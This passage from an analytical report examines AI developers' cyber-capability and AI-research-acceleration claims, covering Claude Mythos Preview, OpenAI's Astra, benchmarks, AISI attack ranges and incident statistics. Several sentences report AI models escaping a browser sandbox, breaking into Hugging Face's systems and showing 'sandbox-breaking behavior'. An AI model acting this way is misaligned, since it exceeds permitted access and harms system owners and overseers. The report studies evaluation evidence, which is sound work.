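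This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, whose experts saw Astra escape a browser's sandbox, because the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI applies the word to the official release of a browser and to an operating system in a specially protected configuration. Irregular writes "fully hardened" but doesn't define it there. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the laboratory predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the strength of its protections, how much experts have already searched the code, and how many steps an attack would probably need. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, called Elite.

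The starting conditions may also explain part of the difference. Irregular fixes the attacker's access, tools and budget for each challenge. Some challenges begin with only a text message sent to a phone, which is much harder than starting with a product's source code. So Astra could well break into a hardened browser in OpenAI's laboratory and still fail against Irregular's best-protected targets.

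Astra's failure on all seven Elite targets is weak evidence that it can't break into such targets. If the seven were a random sample, Astra might still be able to break into as many as 35% of all Elite targets. The difficulty groups are also imprecise. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard. Irregular warns that a single challenge's predicted difficulty can be wrong.

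Irregular's finding therefore narrows OpenAI's claim more than it refutes it. There is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-protected products by itself, but not that it can do so in the best-protected ones. Whether that is enough for "many hardened" systems depends on how the phrase is interpreted, and OpenAI made that decision itself. The later GPT-6 Cyber didn't get past fully hardened targets either, so it did not settle the question.

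### Acting before proof

Companies often apply safeguards because they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It said it hadn't determined that the model had passed the threshold but could no longer clearly rule it out. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse and act on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it released the first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity.

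Astra has both kinds of rating. OpenAI believes it meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In biology, the company concluded from the four tests above that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. Anyone who reports that Astra "reached High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity" makes the biology conclusion sound as strong as the cybersecurity one.

The main argument for precaution is that waiting can cost far more than acting. In an invented example, safeguards cost $200 million in delays and lost use, and if the model has the dangerous ability, they reduce the chance of a $200 billion disaster by one percentage point. The safeguards are then worth $2 billion if the model has the ability and nothing if it doesn't, so they pay for themselves once the chance that it does exceeds 10%. This is why the standard for adding safeguards can sensibly be much lower than the standard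 for saying that a model is dangerous. A company that counted only its own losses would set the standard for safeguards too high, because most of the damage would fall on other people.

Safeguards also take time to build. In August, before it had reached a firm conclusion, OpenAI began tightening its internal controls on Astra and pausing internal use that didn't meet the new rules. If it had waited until 1 September, the model would have spent more than three extra weeks under weaker controls. Acting early matters particularly at the Critical level, where a model could do damage during development, before outside users have access to it.

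These precautions have drawbacks, though. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. That restriction also delayed defenders who would have used Astra to find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

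Precautionary ratings can also become permanent by default. If the tests are saturated and no failure can prove that an ability is absent, every later model will get the same label, and the label will no longer distinguish between them. A precautionary verdict is more useful if the developer states what evidence would change it. OpenAI partly does this for Astra in biology, saying that further uplift studies in real laboratories could change its conclusion.

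## When the threshold is itself a rate of progress

In biology and cybersecurity, how far a model is from the trend doesn't prove that it has crossed a danger threshold. Automated AI research is a partial exception. The fear is that each model will help build a stronger one sooner, until abilities improve faster than anyone can test them or put safeguards in place. Some companies therefore define a threshold by how much AI speeds up AI progress, so a break in the trend is some evidence about whether the threshold has been crossed. The evidence is incomplete because progress can also speed up for other reasons, such as a larger computing budget.

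### How companies define the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February, set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Some readers were unsure whether that meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In April, Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it meant doubling the rate of improvement.

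The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is more detailed, and the company's August Risk Report uses the new definition. The table paraphrases both versions alongside OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company and level | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
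| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or overall progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
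| Google, acceleration | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates |
| Google, automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost |

OpenAI's High level is about researchers' productivity, which Anthropic explicitly excludes. Google's acceleration level applies only after progress has sped up, so it can't give advance warning.

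Under Anthropic's July wording, progress counts as doubled only if it is twice as fast as the company would have expected and also twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed significantly to the research. The threshold therefore depends on which years set the baseline. On Epoch's index, the record rose by about six points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year afterwards. Doubling the older pace would give a threshold of about 12 points a year, which the industry has exceeded since late 2024, while doubling the newer pace would give 28. Anthropic has to decide which years were free of significant AI help. If it included years that AI had already sped up, the threshold would rise as AI's contribution grew.

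The threshold is meant as an early warning. In the policy's example, normal progress is equivalent to multiplying a developer's resources by nine each year, and doubled progress is equivalent to multiplying them by 81. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the main concern in the August report is progress equivalent to multiplying resources by between a thousand and ten billion in one year. At the example's normal rate, that much progress would take about three to ten years.

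Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He objects more to the habit of revising thresholds as models approach them, and expects any leading company to change a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

### Anthropic's explanation for Mythos

Anthropic had to apply the threshold to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when its index showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the new slope began. That range includes a doubling, but Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day didn't think it was close to replacing researchers. Anthropic also gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress.

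The most direct evidence came from interviews, in which the people behind the advances that Anthropic could identify said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this is also the evidence it is least able to support publicly, because the details would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers more information, but other readers can't check how much of the gain these advances explain. Interviewees may also forget routine help, such as faster debugging, when they recall where an idea came from.

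Anthropic also checked early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that they were real but smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic notes that it concentrated on claims in the AI's favour. This limits the finding, because checking only those claims can reduce the credit given to AI but can't reveal cases where people gave it too little.

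The third reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so even if AI caused the acceleration, it would have been those models. This is correct, but it also means that a steady slope can't rule out that a new model speeds up research, because Mythos Preview's own effect could appear only in its successors.

Anthropic's conclusion is still plausible because the jump has other good explanations. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that the jump might be a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or the result of an unusually large increase in training computation. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times larger. He also considers whether models are learning general skills for working as agents, or AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, either of which would make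 faster progress continue.

These explanations predict different results for later models. A one-off increase in size should produce a single step up, then progress at roughly the old rate. AI-driven research should keep pushing models further above the old trend line. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's abilities in AI research were on the expected trend line. Mowshowitz writes that the company's next internal model, Model 2, was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress, though he suspects the index understates the gain. So far, this looks more like a single step than a runaway acceleration, but a few months of models is too little evidence to be sure.

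### From faster work to faster progress

Anthropic's fourth reason is that more productive staff don't produce equally faster progress. Technical staff it surveyed estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so having twice as many ideas doesn't give researchers twice as many results from the same computers. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

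*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagrees with both parts of this estimate. It doubts that the gain was fourfold, if that means the same benefit as staff working four hours for every one. But it calculates that a true fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the threshold.

The disagreement is over how strongly the pace of progress depends on researchers' output. If the pace is proportional to a fixed power of output, Redwood's figures imply a power of about 0.4, so output would have to grow between five and six times to double the pace. Anthropic's figures imply a power of about 0.19, so the fourfold gain would speed up progress by only 30%, and doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40 times. The same survey result could therefore mean that the threshold is close or still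 far away.

Code output is an even less direct measure of progress. METR (2026) considered what an eightfold increase in code would mean for researchers who spend half their time coding. If AI doesn't help with the other half, their overall output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Using the powers above, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast on Redwood's figures and 1.2 times as fast on Anthropic's. The estimate depends heavily on the share of time spent coding, which METR says is very uncertain. But on these figures, a company can report a dramatic rise in AI-written code and still be well short of doubling its rate of progress.

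### How long a change takes to show

If progress doubled from 14 to 28 index points a year, the frontier would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months and 7 points above it after six. Given the width of Epoch's intervals, a typical record would still be well inside the expected range after three months and at about its edge after six.

| New pace | Points a year | Above old trend after 3 months | After 6 months | Time to get 7 points above |
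|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 21 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 1 year |
| 2 times | 28 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 months |
| 5 times | 70 | 14 | 28 | 6 weeks |

OpenAI's fivefold threshold would be much easier to detect than Anthropic's, but far more would have changed by the time it was detected. Even if the rate of progress only doubled, the frontier would advance 14 points in the six months before the change became clear, which is a full year of progress at the old rate.

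A gradual acceleration would take longer to detect. If the pace rose steadily over a year from 14 to 28 points per year, the frontier would be less than two points above the old trend after six months and 7 points above it after twelve. The acceleration would also take time to affect released models. Suppose researchers start using a new model in January, and the first models built with its help come out in June. Even if the pace doubled immediately in June, the evidence would be unclear until about December, nearly a year after researchers started using the new model.

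A developer can shorten the delay by measuring unreleased models, but it also needs signs that appear before the overall pace changes. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR asked Anthropic for such leading indicators. METR agreed with the company's February report that the risk was low, but found the report's evidence inadequate.

The August report includes one possible leading indicator, CoBench, which tests whether models can find the causes of problems that Anthropic has had and already solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. The test leaves out tasks that Mythos Preview could do reliably, so these scores understate how many such problems the models can diagnose. But research also involves choosing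 which problems to work on, and a model that diagnoses known problems well could still be poor at that.

### Conflicting signals in late 2026

By August, Anthropic was reporting signs of acceleration, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company thought its research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

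METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at public discoveries and found a sharp rise in those of security flaws, some acceleration in mathematics, and no dramatic change in optimisations. Companies may have kept their best discoveries secret, so this is weak evidence about what happened inside them. It does show that AI can greatly speed up one kind of research without speeding up every kind.

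In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The index directly measures the overall pace, but it would probably not show a change that began over the summer.

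In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems different from the October finding but doesn't necessarily contradict it. In an invented example, human work produces all 14 points of a year's progress at first, and two years later it produces 8 while AI produces 6. AI has become a major factor, but the pace hasn't changed, because progress through human work has become harder. The recent gains may also have come after the October data. We can't tell from an interview which explanation is right, and a company's chief has reasons to make its progress sound exciting.

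OpenAI's figures point to a much sharper change. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published data on how well its models predicted the company's own code after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that loss, or prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have predicted a slowdown.

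Whether extra computing power could explain this depends on how fast computing power was already growing. As a rough guide, if loss falls in proportion to a power of computation, a sevenfold faster fall requires the logarithm of computation to grow seven times as fast. If computation had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow about 16,000-fold a year, which isn't credible. If OpenAI had been increasing its pretraining computation by only 50% a year, because it was using more computation for later stages of training, growth of about 17-fold a year would be enough. Better training methods or more code in the training data could also lower the loss, whether people or AI made those changes. And if the test includes recent code written by AI, that code may be easier for a similar model to predict.

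Even without those complications, a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean sevenfold faster progress. Predicting code is only one measure of a model, and later training adds many of the abilities that benchmarks test. Epoch's index showed no acceleration close to sevenfold in 2026. To find out how much AI contributed, OpenAI could compare models trained with the same computation and data, which would isolate the effect of better methods. It could then trace who or what had developed those methods. It could also give randomly chosen research teams less AI help for a few months and compare their results with those of other teams.

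## Claude Mythos Preview, claim by claim

Outsiders can rarely check what a company reports about the pace of its own research. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in hacking skill. This claim was easier to check because other organisations could test the model and public databases record the flaws people find in software. That evidence supports one half of Anthropic's claim much better than the other.

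### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced the model on 7 April as "a leap in these cyber skills", which is a trend claim. It also said that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", which is close to a threshold claim, though the announcement named no formal threshold. Anthropic forecast that other developers would soon have similar models and warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

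As evidence, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Two of its three main examples were discoveries: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's access to full control. The age of a flaw shows that people and older tools missed it, but not that an earlier AI model would have, since perhaps nobody had asked one to look.

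Most of the flaws were still secret because the software's makers hadn't fixed them. For many of these, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document without revealing its contents. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written it in April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing discoveries afterwards, but outsiders can't judge how serious the flaws are until the details come out.

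Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available until it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them first on a less risky model. In the meantime, Anthropic gave the model to defenders through Project Glasswing. The project's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small group of companies.

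The decision to restrict access is weak evidence that the model was dangerous, since it could have been a precaution. Another problem, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by the think tank IAPS, is that most evaluations of the model relied mainly on what its developer reported.

### Exploiting flaws

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Someone can notice that a program mishandles memory without knowing how to turn the mistake into a working attack. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender mainly needs the first. A working exploit is still useful to a defender as proof that a suspected flaw is real.

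Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) has the best public evidence on exploitation. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, only one of which focuses on defence, into a cybersecurity index, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, scored about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

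If the old trend had continued, the frontier would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026 and GPT-5.5's around July. Anyone who planned their defences by that trend therefore had about seven months less to prepare than they expected. On general ability, Mythos Preview may have been only about three months ahead.

Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend. But the intervals show only how uncertain each lead is, not how widely ordinary models scatter around the trend. Two models from different companies were above the trend in the same month, which could also mean that the whole field had sped up. If so, only part of Mythos's seven-month lead is specific to Mythos.

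An index like this depends on many small decisions. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them allow the full attack the test requires. Epoch therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. Under this rule, a model that exploited 292 flaws would score 50% instead of 33%. Epoch also tried other ceilings, and its results barely changed for any value of 50% or more.

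Much of the evidence for Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks, and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench contains 405 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited every flaw in it that Anthropic tested. Attackers had already exploited all of these contracts between 2020 and 2025, so the model's training data may have included accounts of some of the attacks. But such accounts can't easily explain the whole lead, because AISI built its networks itself.

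### Attacking a whole network

A real intrusion takes many steps, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could combine them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Because these exercises test skills one at a time, AISI also used a cyber range, a practice network on which the model has to carry out an entire attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them all.

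Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The important change was that Mythos Preview sometimes finished, which fits the way a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long task.

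Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. An attacker could also keep trying, as long as the failed attempts didn't alert anyone.

The simulated networks on AISI's range had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. It also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once inside, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with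 industrial equipment.

The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of the model. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had completed the "Cooling Tower" range before.

The same publication also measures the trend with a time horizon like METR's, but for cyber tasks and at an 80% success rate. In February 2026, AISI calculated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace, but AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI also stated that the data don't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

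### Why GPT-5.5 looked just as good

In late April, many people concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. On AISI's hardest exercises, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today, and The Decoder noted that the gap was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 had also completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) described GPT-5.5 as comparable to Mythos but, unlike Mythos, generally available. If an equally strong model was already available to the public and nothing terrible had happened, Anthropic's caution looked exaggerated.

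The comparison was fair for the version that AISI had tested at that point. But Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through development) and the stronger one that Glasswing partners received on 7 April. The early one was close to GPT-5.5. Reports of a tie and reports of a large gap were often about different models with the same name.

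Some tests were also too easy to show the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit on how much text the model could produce. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym were hard enough to show a gap.

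The range results aren't decisive on their own either, and the case for a real difference depends on many tests agreeing. In AISI's later tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", and the newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. If the models were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least that large would still appear about 37% of the time.

### Finding flaws

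The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. IAPS read Anthropic's assessments as showing that the model's most significant advance was in finding unknown flaws. Epoch AI came close to the opposite view because it found no public benchmark of discovery still hard enough to measure such an advance.

Epoch instead counted the vulnerabilities rated high or critical that 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla, published in the public CVE catalogue. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch later reported that it kept rising, to around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly total before the announcement was about 490.

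The number of flaws found depends on both how hard people look and how good their tools are. If an organisation spends 3.6 times as much on searching and finds 3.6 times as many flaws, its tools may not have improved. Project Glasswing caused a surge in this kind of spending. At the price Anthropic set for use after the credits ran out, $100 million would pay for the model to read four trillion tokens, enough to go through a ten-million-token program 400,000 times. OpenAI was funding a similar effort called Daybreak.

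The first thorough search of an old program can turn up flaws that have accumulated for decades, while an equally good search a year later finds only newer flaws. The counts also include flaws that people or other models found. This makes the July figure especially weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because stronger models had come out by then.

The partners' accounts are positive but don't isolate the model's contribution. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported getting a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks, but it credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, did find Mythos Preview better than earlier models. None of these organisations appears to have run an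 older model on the same code with the same budget, which would show how much Mythos Preview added.

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Experts have examined its code unusually closely, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

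Epoch AI reasonably takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. But curl may also have had almost no serious flaws left, in which case even a perfect searcher would have found almost nothing. A fairer test would secretly add some difficult flaws to a copy of the code and count how many each tool found. The curl result does show that the model doesn't find serious flaws in every program it searches, though the phrase "every major operating system and every major web browser" might have led some readers to think it does.

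The startup AISLE challenged Anthropic more directly, reporting that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If small models can do this work, both defenders and attackers could run thousands of cheap copies in parallel, so restricting access to Mythos Preview would do less to keep the skill from spreading.

However, recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it. Anthropic had found and announced these flaws, so AISLE knew where to look. Mythos Preview had to find them in huge programs where nearly all the code was sound. A test on known flaws also can't measure false alarms, which largely determine whether a tool is useful.

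Suppose a program has 100,000 sections of code, ten of which contain a serious flaw. Two hypothetical models each recognise nine of the ten, so they would tie on a test like AISLE's. They differ only in how often they wrongly flag sound code.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound sections wrongly flagged | 5% | 0.1% |
| Real flaws flagged | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | about 5,000 | about 100 |
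| Checking time at 30 minutes each | about 2,500 hours | about 55 hours |

A small team could act on Model B's list within two weeks, but would probably give up on Model A's. Epoch thinks this difference is Mythos Preview's main advantage in discovery. Mythos Preview can often confirm a suspected flaw by building a working exploit, which rules out false alarms and shows which flaws matter most. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and curl's maintainers both remarked on how few false alarms they got. Four of the five reports on curl were wrong, but four false alarms are few to check for a whole program.

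Earlier models could also find vulnerabilities. IAPS notes that an AI model found its first unknown vulnerability in 2024 and that Opus 4.6 found over 500 in open-source software in early 2026. Mythos Preview found thousands, but in a bigger campaign. It was very good at finding flaws and probably produced more usable results than its predecessors. How much more it would find for the same money is still unknown.

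### After the release

If Mythos-level models made serious attacks much easier, we might expect more attacks once the public could use one. The public gained access to one in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has broader filters on dangerous requests, as with the 5.2 versions.

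Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran in June and September, and finds no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

Smaller polls can reliably detect only larger changes. In an invented example where two polls each ask 1,000 people and 10% report an incident in June, the September figure would have to reach about 14% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A rise to 12.5% could easily go unnoticed. The June poll also came two months after Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview, so the comparison would miss any rise that had already happened by then. Polls of individuals are also a poor way to detect break-ins at companies, because the companies' customers may never find out.

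Records of AI-assisted attacks show a different pattern. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Its compilers judged that AI did attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 ones. They warn that they count published reports, not attacks, and journalists and security firms had more reason to look for AI in 2026. The database and the polls can both be right, because even if a few hundred attacks doubled, a national poll would barely change unless some of them harmed millions of people.

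Flat figures fit at least three explanations. The first is that Mythos was a false alarm. The exploitation results make it hard to believe that the alarm was wrong about the model's ability. In July, OpenAI's models combined at least three previously unknown flaws when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so such skills work outside the laboratory. But the alarm could still have been wrong about the harm, because criminals who already make money from stolen passwords and unpatched software may have little use for expensive new exploits.

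Another possibility is that the precautions worked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and it announces access for about 150 more organisations. Fable 5's filters restricted public access to its hacking skills. An unplanned suspension also meant that fewer people could use the model for part of the time between the polls. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that three days after the release, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and the World Economic Forum's *AI speeds cybercrime by exposing flaws, and other cybersecurity news* (2026) describes a suspension of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

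The harm may also come later. IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and could match Mythos Preview by November 2026, after the September poll, or sooner. Some of those models can be downloaded, so no company could filter how people use them.

The defensive effort could also contribute to a delay. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was, and everyone who hasn't installed it is exposed. IAPS cites an average of 20 hours from disclosure to confirmed exploitation in April 2026, down from 23 days in 2025. It also cites a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% of which installed fixes monthly or more often. If a system is updated once a quarter, each fix takes about 45 days on average to reach it. Publishing thousands of new flaws therefore gives attackers more ways into neglected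 systems, even though it makes the best-maintained ones safer.

All three explanations predict roughly flat figures in September, so the polls do little to separate them. Suppose someone considers the three equally likely, and thinks flat figures had a 95% chance after a false alarm, 80% if precautions worked and 70% if harm was on its way. After seeing flat figures, they should update from 33% each to about 39%, 33% and 29%. The polls are much stronger evidence against a fourth possibility, that releasing a Mythos-class model with safeguards would quickly cause a large wave of incidents among ordinary people.

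Better data could show which explanation fits better. If precautions held the harm back, attacks should rise when an equally capable model becomes available without them. If the harm is just taking time to appear, attacks on recently fixed flaws should rise first at organisations that are slow to install the fixes. IAPS proposed a federal bureau of cyber statistics to collect this kind of data.

Anthropic's safeguards will keep changing. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic considered the safeguards as strong as before. If Anthropic is right, the change mostly means that fewer legitimate requests are blocked, but if not, incident figures from late 2026 onwards will reflect weaker precautions as well as a stronger model.

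### Verdicts on the April claims

| Anthropic's claim | Main evidence | Trend verdict | Threshold verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leap in exploiting flaws | Epoch AI's cyber index: 7 months ahead (3 to 13) | Ahead of trend | Can build working attacks on some real software; success against well-defended targets not shown |
| A leap in finding flaws | Published flaws up 262% in May, during a surge in spending; one minor flaw in curl; AISLE's small models | Not established | Highly capable, but earlier models may already have had much of the ability |
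| AI surpasses all but the most skilled people at both | Mozilla's comparison with elite researchers; AISI's expert-level exercises | Doesn't depend on the pace of progress | Plausible, but not tested against people under equal conditions |
| Without safeguards, attacks could become more frequent and destructive | AISI's ranges: 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 completed; flat polls after Fable 5 | Ahead of AISI's earlier trend; new pace unclear | Can attack small, undefended networks once inside; cannot rule out attacks on defended ones |

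## How reports, announcements and headlines merge the two claims

Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview "a leap in these cyber skills", and the evidence supported that much better for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Readers can only notice this difference if the headline still includes it. Writers have to shorten the claim at each stage between the test results and the headline, and the words they drop may be the ones that show whether it concerns the pace of progress or a specific danger.

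### Six errors

Each error below starts from the wording of a real document. The examples show how the errors happen, not how common they are. In some cases the writer was careful, but a hurried reader could still misunderstand.

1. One word covers both claims. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the model's arrival "an inflection point in the history of the AI industry". A reader could conclude that AI in general had started to improve faster and also that a new danger had arrived. The first conclusion needs a lasting change in the slope of general progress, which one model can't establish. The second needs tests of hacking, where Mythos Preview did do unusually well.

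2. A crossed threshold becomes a general breakthrough. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* describes the rating as "a significant escalation in both what its AI models can do" and the safeguards they need. That could sound like a jump in everything Astra does. The rating covers only hacking, and Astra's general score in September was within a point of Epoch AI's trend line.

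3. An ordinary general score becomes proof of hype. Artificial Analysis first summed up Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as having "similar performance", which invites the conclusion that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The firm didn't draw that conclusion, and its index wasn't designed to test it. In direct tests of hacking, Astra was well ahead.

4. "On trend" becomes "safe". In late 2025, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a "low-risk incremental improvement" for two particular threat models. Someone who forgets that limit might think any model on the trend line is low-risk. But if the last model was just below a danger threshold, an ordinary step is enough to cross it.

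5. "Cannot rule out" becomes a finding. On 8 August 2026, the headline of iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) turned an open question into a fact, although the page's own summary kept the words "cannot rule out". OpenAI had found only that its evidence was too weak to exclude the ability.

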